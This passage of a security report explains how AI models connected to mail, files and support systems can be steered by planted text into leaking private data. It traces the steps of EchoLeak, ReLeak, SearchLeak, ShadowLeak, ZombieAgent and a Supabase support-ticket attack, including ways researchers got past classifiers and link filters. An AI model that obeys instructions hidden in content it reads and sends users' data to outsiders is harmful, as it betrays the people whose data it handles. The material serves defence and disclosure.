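# The business and personal data given to language models, and how prompt injection can steal it

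## How company data reaches a language model and how planted text can send it out

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text in reply. Its training gives it general knowledge, but not the contents of last week's emails or the terms of one customer's contract. Companies therefore connect models to their mailboxes, support desks, customer databases, shared documents and system logs, and individuals connect them to their calendars and message histories. This makes the assistants far more useful, but it also means they read text written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and the model may carry them out while working for someone else. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. When the instructions are to collect private data and send it to the attacker, the unauthorized transfer is called exfiltration.

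### One question, step by step

Suppose an account manager at a software firm asks the company's assistant what a customer, Harlow Freight, said about renewing its contract. (Both firms are fictional.) The program that surrounds the model first combines standing instructions from the assistant's maker and the employer, the question, and usually a description of the tools the model may use. This text goes into the context window, which holds all the text the model can read when it produces an answer. The window doesn't yet include what Harlow Freight said, so the model could only guess.

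The model gets the missing facts through retrieval, which means searching a store of text and copying the best matches into the context window. According to Microsoft, before Microsoft 365 Copilot sends an employee's question to the model, it searches for related material through Microsoft Graph (the interface to a company's mail, chats and files) and adds what it finds to the question. Microsoft calls this step grounding.

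Other assistants let the model request the search. The model generates a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and gives the search terms. Ordinary software runs the search and pastes the result into the window. The model then continues and may make another call. A language model that can call tools and take several steps on a user's behalf is called an agent.

A connector links the assistant to each outside system, letting the model read from the system and sometimes write to it. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for building them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) describes the two sides of an MCP connection. An MCP server publishes a set of tools for one system, such as a search of SharePoint (Microsoft's store for shared documents) or a reader for Teams chats. Claude, as the MCP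 client, discovers those tools through the server and handles functions such as authentication.

At the software firm, the search returns three emails, Harlow Freight's record from the sales system, a contract, and an internal pricing memo. Two of the emails are between colleagues, and the third came from an address outside the company. The software copies all six items into the window below the question, and the model answers that Harlow Freight will renew if it can keep last year's price.

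By then the context window holds information the account manager never asked for. The pricing memo gives the lowest price the firm would accept, and the customer record has names and telephone numbers. The search brought in these details because the text around them matched. An outsider wrote the email that answers the question. An assistant that never read outsiders' text could not do this job, so the rule "keep untrusted text away from the model" is harder to follow than it sounds.

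Connectors differ in when they copy data. Microsoft separates synced connectors, which index an outside system ahead of time, from federated ones, which query it when a user asks a question. According to a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026), federated connectors work through MCP and store nothing at Microsoft. For Google Drive, OpenAI similarly offers an ordinary connection that looks things up on request and an index that an administrator can set up separately. An index matters to an attacker because planted text can stay in it for months until someone's question matches it.

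### What the main assistants can connect to

Copilot has access to the most data before any connectors are added. It draws on a user's emails, files, chats, meetings, people, projects, accounts and sales opportunities, along with the public web and anything the user attaches. It uses work data by default for people with the paid Copilot licence. Microsoft's *Extend Copilot's knowledge with Copilot connectors* lists over 100 ready-made connectors to non-Microsoft products. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* directory listed 1,050 for Claude in late 2026. OpenAI's *Connect your favorite business tools to ChatGPT* gives a shorter selection. Google's *Connect a third-party data source* covers Gemini Enterprise, the company version of Gemini, and lists about twenty sources in general release and several dozen in public preview. The table gives examples from these lists, which date from between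 May and November 2026.

| Assistant | Mail, calendars, chat and meetings | Documents and wikis | Customers, sales and support | Code, databases and other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outlook, Teams, Google Calendar, Zoom | SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive, Dropbox, Confluence, Notion | Salesforce, HubSpot, Zendesk, ServiceNow, Intercom, Gong sales-call transcripts | GitHub, GitLab, Jira, Oracle and Microsoft databases, Workday |
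| ChatGPT | Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, Teams, Slack | Google Drive, SharePoint, Box, Dropbox | Salesforce, HubSpot, Stripe | GitHub, Snowflake, BigQuery, Databricks |
| Claude | Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Teams, Slack, Zoom | Google Drive, SharePoint, OneDrive, Notion, Box, Confluence | HubSpot, Shopify | Jira, Supabase, QuickBooks |
| Gemini Enterprise | Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Chat, Outlook, Teams, Slack | Google Drive, SharePoint, OneDrive, Box, Dropbox, Confluence | HubSpot, ServiceNow; in preview Salesforce, Zendesk, Dynamics 365 | Jira; in preview GitHub, GitLab, PagerDuty |

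Google also sells Gemini as an ordinary app. With a work account, Gemini can use Calendar, Docs, Drive, Gmail, Keep and Tasks. With a personal account, it can also use photographs and, on Android phones, place calls and send messages, including through WhatsApp.

Many connectors can send data out as well as pull it in. Google's *Connect Gemini to your favorite work tools* defines them as integrations that pull data in, and most people probably think of them that way. But Google's record of actions added to Gemini Enterprise includes sending Outlook mail with attachments (December 2025), updating Zendesk tickets (February 2026), sending Slack messages (May 2026), and emailing replies from the Zoho Desk support system (June 2026). A company that connected one of these systems in order to search it may have an assistant that can write there too.

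### Why planted text works

The account manager's question and the outsider's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Developers label the standing instructions, the user's words and the material that tools return, and they train models to treat text with a tool label as information, not instructions. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that this training is unreliable because models are useful for their ability to follow plain-language instructions, and they will follow them from any source. Willison is the software developer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022. He adds that the outcome varies from run to run, so a model that ignores a planted instruction once may act on it another time.

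His argument rests mostly on observed product failures. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the models. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each in five labels in turn (standing instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output), and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

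Ye and colleagues then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels in place, it gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. When they removed every label, the average was 83%. Putting the whole conversation under the user's label should have brought it close to zero, but it was 85% again. Inside the model, text that sounded like reasoning counted as reasoning whatever its label. They found the same for text written like a user's request but placed under a tool's label, which is how an instruction in a stranger's email reaches the model.

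The measurement also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, planted text succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifier showed the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% of the time in the group where it showed the most. The gardening result comes from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues report similar patterns in other models, but developers have released stronger models since. The study is therefore better evidence about why injection works than about how often it works now, which varies a great deal between models and tests.

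Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a very similar attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers made that problem manageable by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which receive instructions and data in the same language through the same channel. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) accept that the two attacks share a root cause but think the comparison makes people complacent. A successful SQL injection usually stays within one database, whereas an injected model can use whatever permissions and tools the application has. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has made the same objection.

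### Who is the attacker

In what Brodt and colleagues call direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to get something out of the application that its owner did not intend. Indirect prompt injection makes the user the victim, and the attacker only has to place text where the assistant will look for it. The account manager has done nothing unusual, and the attacker may never have touched the assistant. One poisoned document can affect every employee whose assistant retrieves it.

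Someone who misuses a public chatbot can reach only what the chatbot can access on behalf of the public. But an outsider whose email gets into an employee's context window may be able to use that employee's access during that session. Willison complains that developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules to get, for example, a recipe for napalm. They conclude that the embarrassment belongs to the model's maker, and leave their own applications vulnerable.

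Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack, but they add that no jailbreak is necessary if the planted instruction asks for something the model would do in the normal course of work. This matters for business data because finding a contract and emailing it to somebody is normal work for an assistant. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against a request that is dangerous only because of who made it.

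### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that a model that obeys a planted instruction can leak data only if the system combines three things, which he named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can control, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each connected source can supply one or more of these. A private source holds data an attacker would want. An entry point is a source where an outsider can place text. A way out is any channel through which data can reach an outsider.

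In the Harlow Freight example, the document store and the sales system are private sources because they hold the pricing memo and the customer record, and the mailbox is an entry point. Even if the assistant only displays an answer to the account manager, data can get out through a chat window that can show pictures, because the window fetches them from web addresses and a web address can contain text. If planted instructions lead the model to include an image whose address contains the lowest acceptable price, the account manager's browser sends that price to whoever runs the server at that address. A link does the same once somebody clicks it. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way out, and calls the variety of such channels almost limitless.

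Some of these paths operate with no attacker present. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use information from a connected app to shape its web search queries. By design, information from a private mailbox can therefore reach an outside server, and few users would think of a web search as a way for it to leave.

Willison lists products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and early 2025, starting with ChatGPT and including Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude's iPhone app. He names no company or person who lost data to a criminal. He writes that the makers fixed almost all of the faults promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the product. The models could still read planted instructions but could no longer send data out that way. This approach depends on one maker controlling the whole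 product. When customers combine connectors from several suppliers, as MCP encourages them to do, no single maker can block every route, and each added connector increases the number of possible combinations.

The trifecta is a test only for data theft. Even if a system can't send data out, a planted instruction can still make it give the account manager a false report of what the customer said.

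### When one source does everything

Willison's example of a single tool with all three roles is the MCP server of GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. It can read issues, which are public comments and bug reports that anyone with an account may file, as well as private code repositories. It can also open pull requests, which are proposed changes that may be visible to the public. Shortly before he wrote, researchers had shown that an outsider could file an issue that caused private material to be made public through the tool.

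A mailbox is a more familiar and common example. It holds private information, anyone with the address can write to it, and it can send messages. How much of this an assistant can read or do depends on the connector. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector reads Outlook mail, SharePoint and OneDrive files, and Teams chats. If an organisation turns on the connector's write tools, it can also send and forward email as the user. Claude refuses attachments in outgoing messages, each user has a cap on sends and recipients, and every email carries a header that marks it as the work of an agent. In the normal modes, the user must confirm a message before it is sent. In the mode that approves actions automatically, an email can be sent without that confirmation unless an automated check flags it as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

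The confirmation step depends on the attention of the person who clicks, and some uses of these systems have nobody watching. OpenAI lets eligible ChatGPT users set up tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives. An outsider's email can then both start the task and carry the planted text. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product. As a safeguard, the task pauses if an action needs approval, but users can change which actions need it. For eligible apps, they can allow every supported action without being asked again.

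### Whose permissions the assistant uses

The results of the assistant's search for Harlow Freight depended on its permissions in the mailbox and the sales system. These permissions are usually set up in one of two ways. With delegated permissions, the connector acts as the signed-in user and can open whatever that user can open. With application permissions, the software has its own rights, often through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

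Copilot and Claude's Microsoft 365 connector both use the employee's own access rights. Microsoft states that Copilot "only accesses data that an individual user is authorized to access", and Anthropic does not support service account sign-in for its connector. These limits prevent one employee from using the assistant to read another's mail, but they do little about indirect injection, because planted text works inside the victim's session and has the victim's rights. Microsoft 365's audit log, which according to Anthropic records the user, operation and resource for every call, would presumably show the reading under the employee's name.

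An employee's access rights can also be wider than the employee realises. Anthropic's connector needs permission to read every SharePoint site the user can open, and a company cannot limit it to a few chosen sites, because the underlying search covers the whole organisation. The connector can therefore read a folder that someone shared with "everyone" years ago, even if the employee doesn't know it exists.

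Shared agents add to the risk. A company may build one agent for a whole team and give it a single connection to each system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes both this design and one in which each person signs in with their own account. Agents in Slack generally rely on shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run to let someone sign in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent uses each user's own sign-in by default, but its maker can have it run on the maker's credentials instead. Microsoft warns that this can expose data to people who should not have it, and it shows makers a warning when they change the default.

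This choice determines how much data could be stolen. Say the account manager can open 40 customer records and the sales system holds 9,000. Planted text that takes over the account manager's assistant can reach only those 40. The same text in a shared agent whose service account can read the whole system can reach all 9,000, even if the person using the agent has no access to the sales system. But a service account that can read only a single folder puts less at risk than a finance director's personal login. For shared agents, OpenAI recommends service accounts over personal ones, with access to no more than the agent needs.

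### What to ask of each source

Before a company connects a source, it helps to know what the source holds, including anything a search might retrieve by accident, as happened with the pricing memo. It then helps to know what people use the source for, because some sources, such as a support desk, cannot work without messages from strangers and so cannot simply be closed to them.

People without a login can often write to a data source too. For example, a form on the company website may fill in some fields of a sales database, so outsiders can add text to it even if it looks closed to them. Data could leave through a message, a public reply, a web request or an image in the model's answer, and this route may belong to a different connector from the one that let the planted text in.

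## Email

People connect assistants to their mailboxes so that they have less email to read. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 mail assistants and gives summarising the latest emails and finding last week's invoice as typical requests. Many assistants also draft replies. When connected to Gmail, ChatGPT reads incoming mail and answers questions about conversations, meetings and invitations, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The most useful answers often come from old threads. For example, the account manager who asked about Harlow Freight needed one sentence from an easily forgotten email.

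### What a mailbox holds

Few people choose what to keep in their email, so a work mailbox fills up with contracts, price negotiations, attachments and years of casual remarks about colleagues and customers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) lists what a company mailbox connected to a language model can expose: personal and health data, deal details, legal strategy and login credentials. Radware sells security products, but readers can check the list by searching their own inboxes for "confidential".

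Mailboxes also give access to other accounts. Most websites email a reset link when someone forgets a password, and many email a one-time code to confirm a login. The security firm Varonis says its researchers could have reached both kinds of message through Microsoft's Copilot. Unlike old contracts, these messages soon become useless, so a thief has to request one and read it quickly.

Much of this information belongs to people who never connected an account to a language model. In one of Radware's tests, described below, the attack stole an employee's name and home address from a personnel email in someone else's inbox.

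### Why email is the easiest entry point

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study knows only the victim's email address, and has no password, no access to the victim's computer and no control over the assistant. The attacker sends a message, and its text stays in the mailbox until the assistant reads it. An outsider would find it harder to plant text in most other sources, because somebody has to share a document or open a form to the public first.

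The victim may not notice anything odd. Radware points out that a sender can hide some of an email's text from a person while the model still reads all of it. Conventional mail filters look for spam, malware and suspicious links, but an email that attacks an assistant can consist of plain sentences about office business.

Many assistants can also send email from the mailbox they read, so a single connector completes the lethal trifecta. Wu and colleagues list searching, drafting, sending and deleting among the operations that these products let a model perform. Removing the ability to send does not make a mailbox safe. In 2025, researchers got data out of Microsoft's Copilot even though it could not send emails on its own.

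### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security, a firm that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' own account. The data moved in five steps:

1. The attacker sends one email to an employee. It reads like an ordinary business message and touches on several subjects that employees often ask about.
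2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a normal work question. The employee does not need to have opened the email.
3. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats. It retrieves the outside email along with internal material and copies both into the context window.
4. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in the window and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
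5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The request passes through one of Microsoft's own services to the attacker's server, which records the address and the data in it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, that the victim would have seen something like a broken image. An instruction in the email also kept Copilot from naming it as a source, so the answer gave no sign that the email was involved.

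The researchers got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule limiting the addresses from which the Copilot page could load images.

According to Ravia, the attack could steal anything in the context window, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee who asked about leave policy would therefore have exposed much less than one who asked about an acquisition, unless the first employee had discussed the acquisition earlier in the same chat.

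Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral's timeline puts the first repairs in April and the full fix in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Aim knew of none either.

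Aim called the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an outsider makes the model use data the outsider should never reach. Willison (2025) thought the pattern was not new and did not need its own name. His objection seems right, since private data and text from outsiders had shared a context window many times before. EchoLeak was new in that it worked in a product companies had bought for their confidential work, and the victim only had to use that product normally.

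### The same weakness in late 2026

After Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, the same research team published three more zero-click leaks in Copilot on 3 December 2026, under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write and test the planted emails. Each attack again began with an email from outside and a normal request from the employee, and Microsoft's protections against planted instructions again failed.

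The three attacks differed in how the data left:

- In the first, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it.
- In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a web address with the data in it. Microsoft's background software then opened the address, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended.
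- In the third, Copilot ran a short program that sent the data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that such programs had no outgoing network access.

The team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers, but complained that there had been too little progress since EchoLeak. The record mostly supports that complaint. Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's route in May 2025, but an outsider's email could still direct the model, and attackers could extract data in new ways, through a document generator and a code tool.

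### SearchLeak

SearchLeak is a separate flaw from EchoLeak, though both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot and both attacks ended with an image address. A different firm found SearchLeak a year later, and it worked without a planted email. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes a link to a genuine microsoft.com address that contained a query for Copilot's company search. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the query as an instruction and carried it out.

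The attacker could send this link by email, Teams, Slack or WhatsApp. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line in an image address. The victim's browser requested the image from Bing, which then sent a request containing the subject line to the attacker's server. In Varonis's example, the subject line contained a security code. Microsoft had a safeguard meant to stop images in Copilot's answers from loading, but it took effect too late.

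Varonis demonstrated only the theft of a subject line. Because Copilot has the victim's access rights, the same method could also have reached the text of emails, meeting notes, and SharePoint and OneDrive files. Varonis mentions salary information and acquisition plans as examples of data that could be exposed. It reports no theft from a real customer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June, before Varonis published, and administrators did not need to do anything, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a severity score of 6.5, lower than the 7.5 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes Microsoft's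 lower score to the click that the attack required. The required click is a fair reason to rank the flaw below EchoLeak, though many careful employees would click a link to a real Microsoft address.

Varonis had found a similar flaw, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot a few months earlier. Paying Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not exposed to it, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis later described a third one-click flaw, CoSnitch, also in consumer Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that an attacker using CoSnitch could at first take only what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, the attacker could also take email addresses and any passwords in the messages. Microsoft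 has patched both Reprompt and CoSnitch.

### ChatGPT and Gmail

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes tests of ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, in which an agent spends five to thirty minutes gathering material and then writes a report. The researchers connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. The inbox held a personnel email with an employee's name and address, and a second email with planted instructions. The user then asked for research on the day's emails about a new-employee process. The agent read both emails and opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the employee's name and address. It did not ask the user for confirmation, and nothing appeared on the screen.

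This took the researchers several attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when they presented the transfer as the user's wish. Later versions of the email worked some of the time, and the final version worked in every repeated test, though Radware does not give the number of tests. A company that tried the first email on its own assistant might have wrongly concluded that the assistant was safe.

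In EchoLeak, the request for the image started in the employee's browser, where the employer's security software might detect it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's computer nor the employer's network handled it. Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware does not name any real victims.

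After that, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given, which should have prevented it from attaching stolen data. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this restriction. The firm reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware also showed that the attack could spread. Instructions in the email made ChatGPT collect other people's addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. According to *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open.

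Another security firm, Check Point, found a different way to steal email in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code for each user in an isolated space, but all of these spaces could reach an internal OpenAI service that stored small pieces of text. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that an attacker first had to get a prompt or a shared conversation to the victim. ChatGPT then fetched instructions from the internal service, read the victim's connected Gmail and left the messages where the attacker's account could collect them. The victim still received a normal answer. OpenAI told Check Point that it had taken the service out of use.

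### Tests across many mail assistants

Each of these disclosures concerns one product, and the firms behind them publish their successful attacks. Wu and colleagues tested more broadly, beginning with 480 controlled trials on four toolkits that developers use to build email agents. Standard injection attacks from earlier research succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. The team then wrote attacks specifically for email, which made the attacker's request look like a routine part of running the mailbox and succeeded in 353 of the 480 trials (73.54%).

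Wu and colleagues then tested 63 finished applications in 870 combinations of application, model and email provider. They hijacked every application at least once, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. They group the possible results into stealing private data, sending phishing emails from the victim's account, giving the user a false answer, and disrupting the mailbox, for example by deleting messages.

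The gap between 8% and 74% matters to anyone buying a mail assistant, because a supplier can truthfully report that its product resisted nearly all the standard attacks when it may still fail against someone who has thought about how email works. Wu and colleagues found that most general-purpose defences did little against their attack. Their prototype defence worked by making the agent check whether the mailbox was really in the condition that the email described, which none of the applications they examined did. The researchers notified 67 suppliers, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk.

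Microsoft's public contest *LLMail-Inject* (2025) also let attackers adapt. Contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and knew which defences it used. To succeed, an email had to be retrieved, get past those defences and make the assistant call a tool correctly. After the first round, the organisers strengthened the defences and ran the contest again. The contest is closer to real conditions than a fixed list of attack texts, because criminals can also keep trying.

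On 7 October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the email security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. This is evidence that criminals have started to try prompt injection by email, but it does not establish that any assistant leaked data.

### Ignoring mail from strangers

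When anyone can write to a mailbox, one defence is to let the assistant read only some of the mail. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They propose sorting sources by how much the company trusts them, answering from internal sources by default, and including outside material only when the user asks for it.

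The argument is plausible, but they ran no experiments. In their table of defences, they also mark the internal-only default as failing against the final, zero-click step of the leak, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that EchoLeak would have failed by design. The discoverers' accounts also conflict. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, but Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

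The table below applies the rule to the attacks in this section. The last column is an inference from how each attack worked, because nobody has tested the rule against them.

| Attack | Where the planted text was | What the user did | Would ignoring unknown senders have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outside email | Asked Copilot a work question | Probably |
| ReLeak | Outside email | Asked Copilot a work question | Probably |
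| ShadowLeak | Outside email | Asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail | Probably |
| ZombieAgent | Outside email or shared file | Asked about Gmail, or gave ChatGPT the file | Only the email version |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked it | No |
| Check Point's attack on ChatGPT | Prompt or shared conversation | Used it in ChatGPT | No |

A stricter rule makes the assistant less useful. If it ignores all outside mail, it misses the message that answered the account manager's question. Worse, it may answer from the two emails between colleagues and present last month's guess as the customer's position. An assistant under such a rule should at least show that it left messages out.

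A looser version of the rule would admit email from outsiders the user has written to before. It would admit Harlow Freight's email, so the account manager would lose little. A recruiter or salesperson would lose a great deal, because applications and new enquiries, the messages they most want sorted, come from strangers. Email from a known sender can still contain planted text if a criminal has taken over the customer's mailbox, or if a colleague forwards a stranger's email from an internal address. Sender names are easy to forge, so the rule would have to rely on the mail system's authentication checks.

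Another option is to let the assistant read a stranger's email but keep that email apart from everything else. Reddy and Gujral suggest that each answer should draw on sources of only one trust level. The assistant could summarise an unknown sender's message, but the pricing memo would not be in the context window, so there would be little to steal. The account manager would have to ask two questions in separate chats and compare the answers. If both questions were in the same chat, the first answer would still be in the context window for the second.

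After EchoLeak, the security firm Truesec advised companies to consider blocking Copilot and similar assistants from corporate email altogether. This stops attackers from reaching the assistant through email, but employees lose its email summaries, searches and drafts. Blocking makes the most sense for the few employees whose email would do serious damage if it leaked, such as those handling acquisitions or legal disputes.

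## Support tickets

A support ticket is a company's record of one request for help. It begins with the customer's message, usually sent by web form or email, and grows as the customer and support staff reply to each other. Suppose an employee of Harlow Freight, the customer in the earlier example, reports that the software has stopped producing invoices. By the end of the week, the ticket may contain the complaint, a telephone number, a log file, an account number and notes that support staff wrote to each other.

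Models can do much of the routine work on such a ticket. They can file it under billing, rate its urgency, find earlier tickets about the same fault, summarise a long thread for whoever takes over the case, and suggest a reply. destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* describes agents that also update customer records and call on other agents. Some agents, including Google's Gemini Enterprise, can also send the reply.

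A support desk has to read messages from strangers, and it can't treat instructions as a warning sign because nearly every ticket asks somebody to do something. A planted instruction can look much like an ordinary customer request, such as "Please check the log and send me the result."

### What customers put in tickets

Two large thefts show what criminals can find in a support system. In both, the intruders used stolen credentials rather than planted text.

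Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, keeps its support cases in Salesforce, a customer database. It had connected Salesforce to Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, so that visitors to its website could contact it. Hackers broke into Salesloft and stole the credentials that linked Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Cloudflare (2025), an intruder used one of them to enter Cloudflare's account on 12 August 2025 and spent several days studying how it stored cases. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

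The stolen text included subject lines, correspondence, and customers' email addresses and telephone numbers, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but some had pasted them into tickets. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for secrets and found 104 of its own API tokens, which are strings that let a program use an account without anyone signing in. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. It still told customers to treat anything they had shared in a ticket as compromised, including logs and passwords.

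Those cases probably contained more than 104 secrets, because that figure covers only tokens that Cloudflare had issued. Customers may also have pasted in keys to other companies' systems, which the thieves were looking for. The same campaign hit hundreds of organisations. SecurityWeek reports that Google's threat researchers concluded its main purpose was to harvest credentials. The thieves searched the data for keys to Amazon's cloud service, logins for private company networks, and credentials for Snowflake, a data storage service (Krebs on Security, 2025).

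At Okta, which companies use to manage their employees' logins, the secrets in support tickets were in the attachments. When something goes wrong, Okta's support staff ask the customer to upload a recording of the browser's traffic, known as a HAR file. Okta (2023) explains that these files help staff reproduce a fault but can also contain session tokens. A website gives the browser a session token after someone signs in, so that they don't have to sign in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token may be able to act as that person without knowing the password.

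Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder opened files in Okta's support system that belonged to 134 customers. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023), reports that the intruder took session tokens from some of the files and used them to hijack the sessions of five customers. The intruder got in through a service account that had permission to view and update support cases, and an assistant that handles tickets needs much the same permissions.

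Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because the support system logged a file differently when someone opened it from the list of files instead of from the case. Weeks later, the company found that the intruder had also downloaded a list of everyone who used the affected support system. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* says that for 99.6% of these people the list gave only a name and an email address. But many of them administered their own companies' login systems, so even these contact details would help an attacker send convincing phishing emails.

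Cloudflare was one of the five customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, a Cloudflare employee had recently opened an Okta ticket that included a session token. Less than two years later, Cloudflare searched its own tickets for its customers' tokens. If people at a security company put secrets in tickets, a company should assume that its customers do too. It could search its old tickets for secrets before connecting an assistant to them, rather than waiting until after a theft.

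### How a ticket reached a secrets table

In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an attacker could use text planted in a support ticket to reach data that no customer or support worker was allowed to see. Their example used Supabase, a service that hosts databases for software developers, and its MCP server, which lets a coding assistant read and change a database. Their test database held support tickets and, in a separate table, secret tokens for connecting to other services.

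Supabase lets developers protect data with row-level security, a set of rules in the database that decide which rows of a table each user may see or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out what each party in the demonstration could do. (Pomerium sells access controls for MCP servers.)

| Who | How they reached the database | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Public support form | Create their own tickets and messages |
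| Support worker | Limited staff role | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's coding assistant | A key exempt from the row-level rules | Run any command on any table |

The data then moved as follows:

1. The attacker, posing as an ordinary customer, files a ticket that contains instructions for an AI assistant.
2. A developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a programming tool, to show the latest support tickets.
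3. The assistant queries the database, and the attacker's message enters its context window.
4. The model follows the instructions and reads every row of the table of secret tokens.
5. It adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message.
6. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads them.

The database worked correctly, and Pomerium points out that the assistant violated no permissions, because its key allowed it to read the tokens and write the message. The fault was that the customer chose the commands and the developer's key authorised them. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because it uses its rights to carry out commands from someone who lacks those rights.

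With a weaker key that gave it only the support worker's role, the assistant couldn't have opened the table of tokens. But it could still have read other customers' tickets, and the thefts at Cloudflare and Okta suggest that these contain plenty worth stealing. To protect them too, the company would have to limit the assistant to the tickets of the customer it is helping.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, treats the case as a real attack. It argues that monitoring could have caught it, because no normal support workflow would read a table of integration tokens. But the assistant belonged to a developer, and developers may have good reasons to look at such a table. An alert would also have had to stop the next command within moments, before the assistant copied the tokens into the ticket.

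The case was a test. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario the researchers had imagined, and Supabase says none of its customers had reported a leak through MCP.

### Supabase's reply

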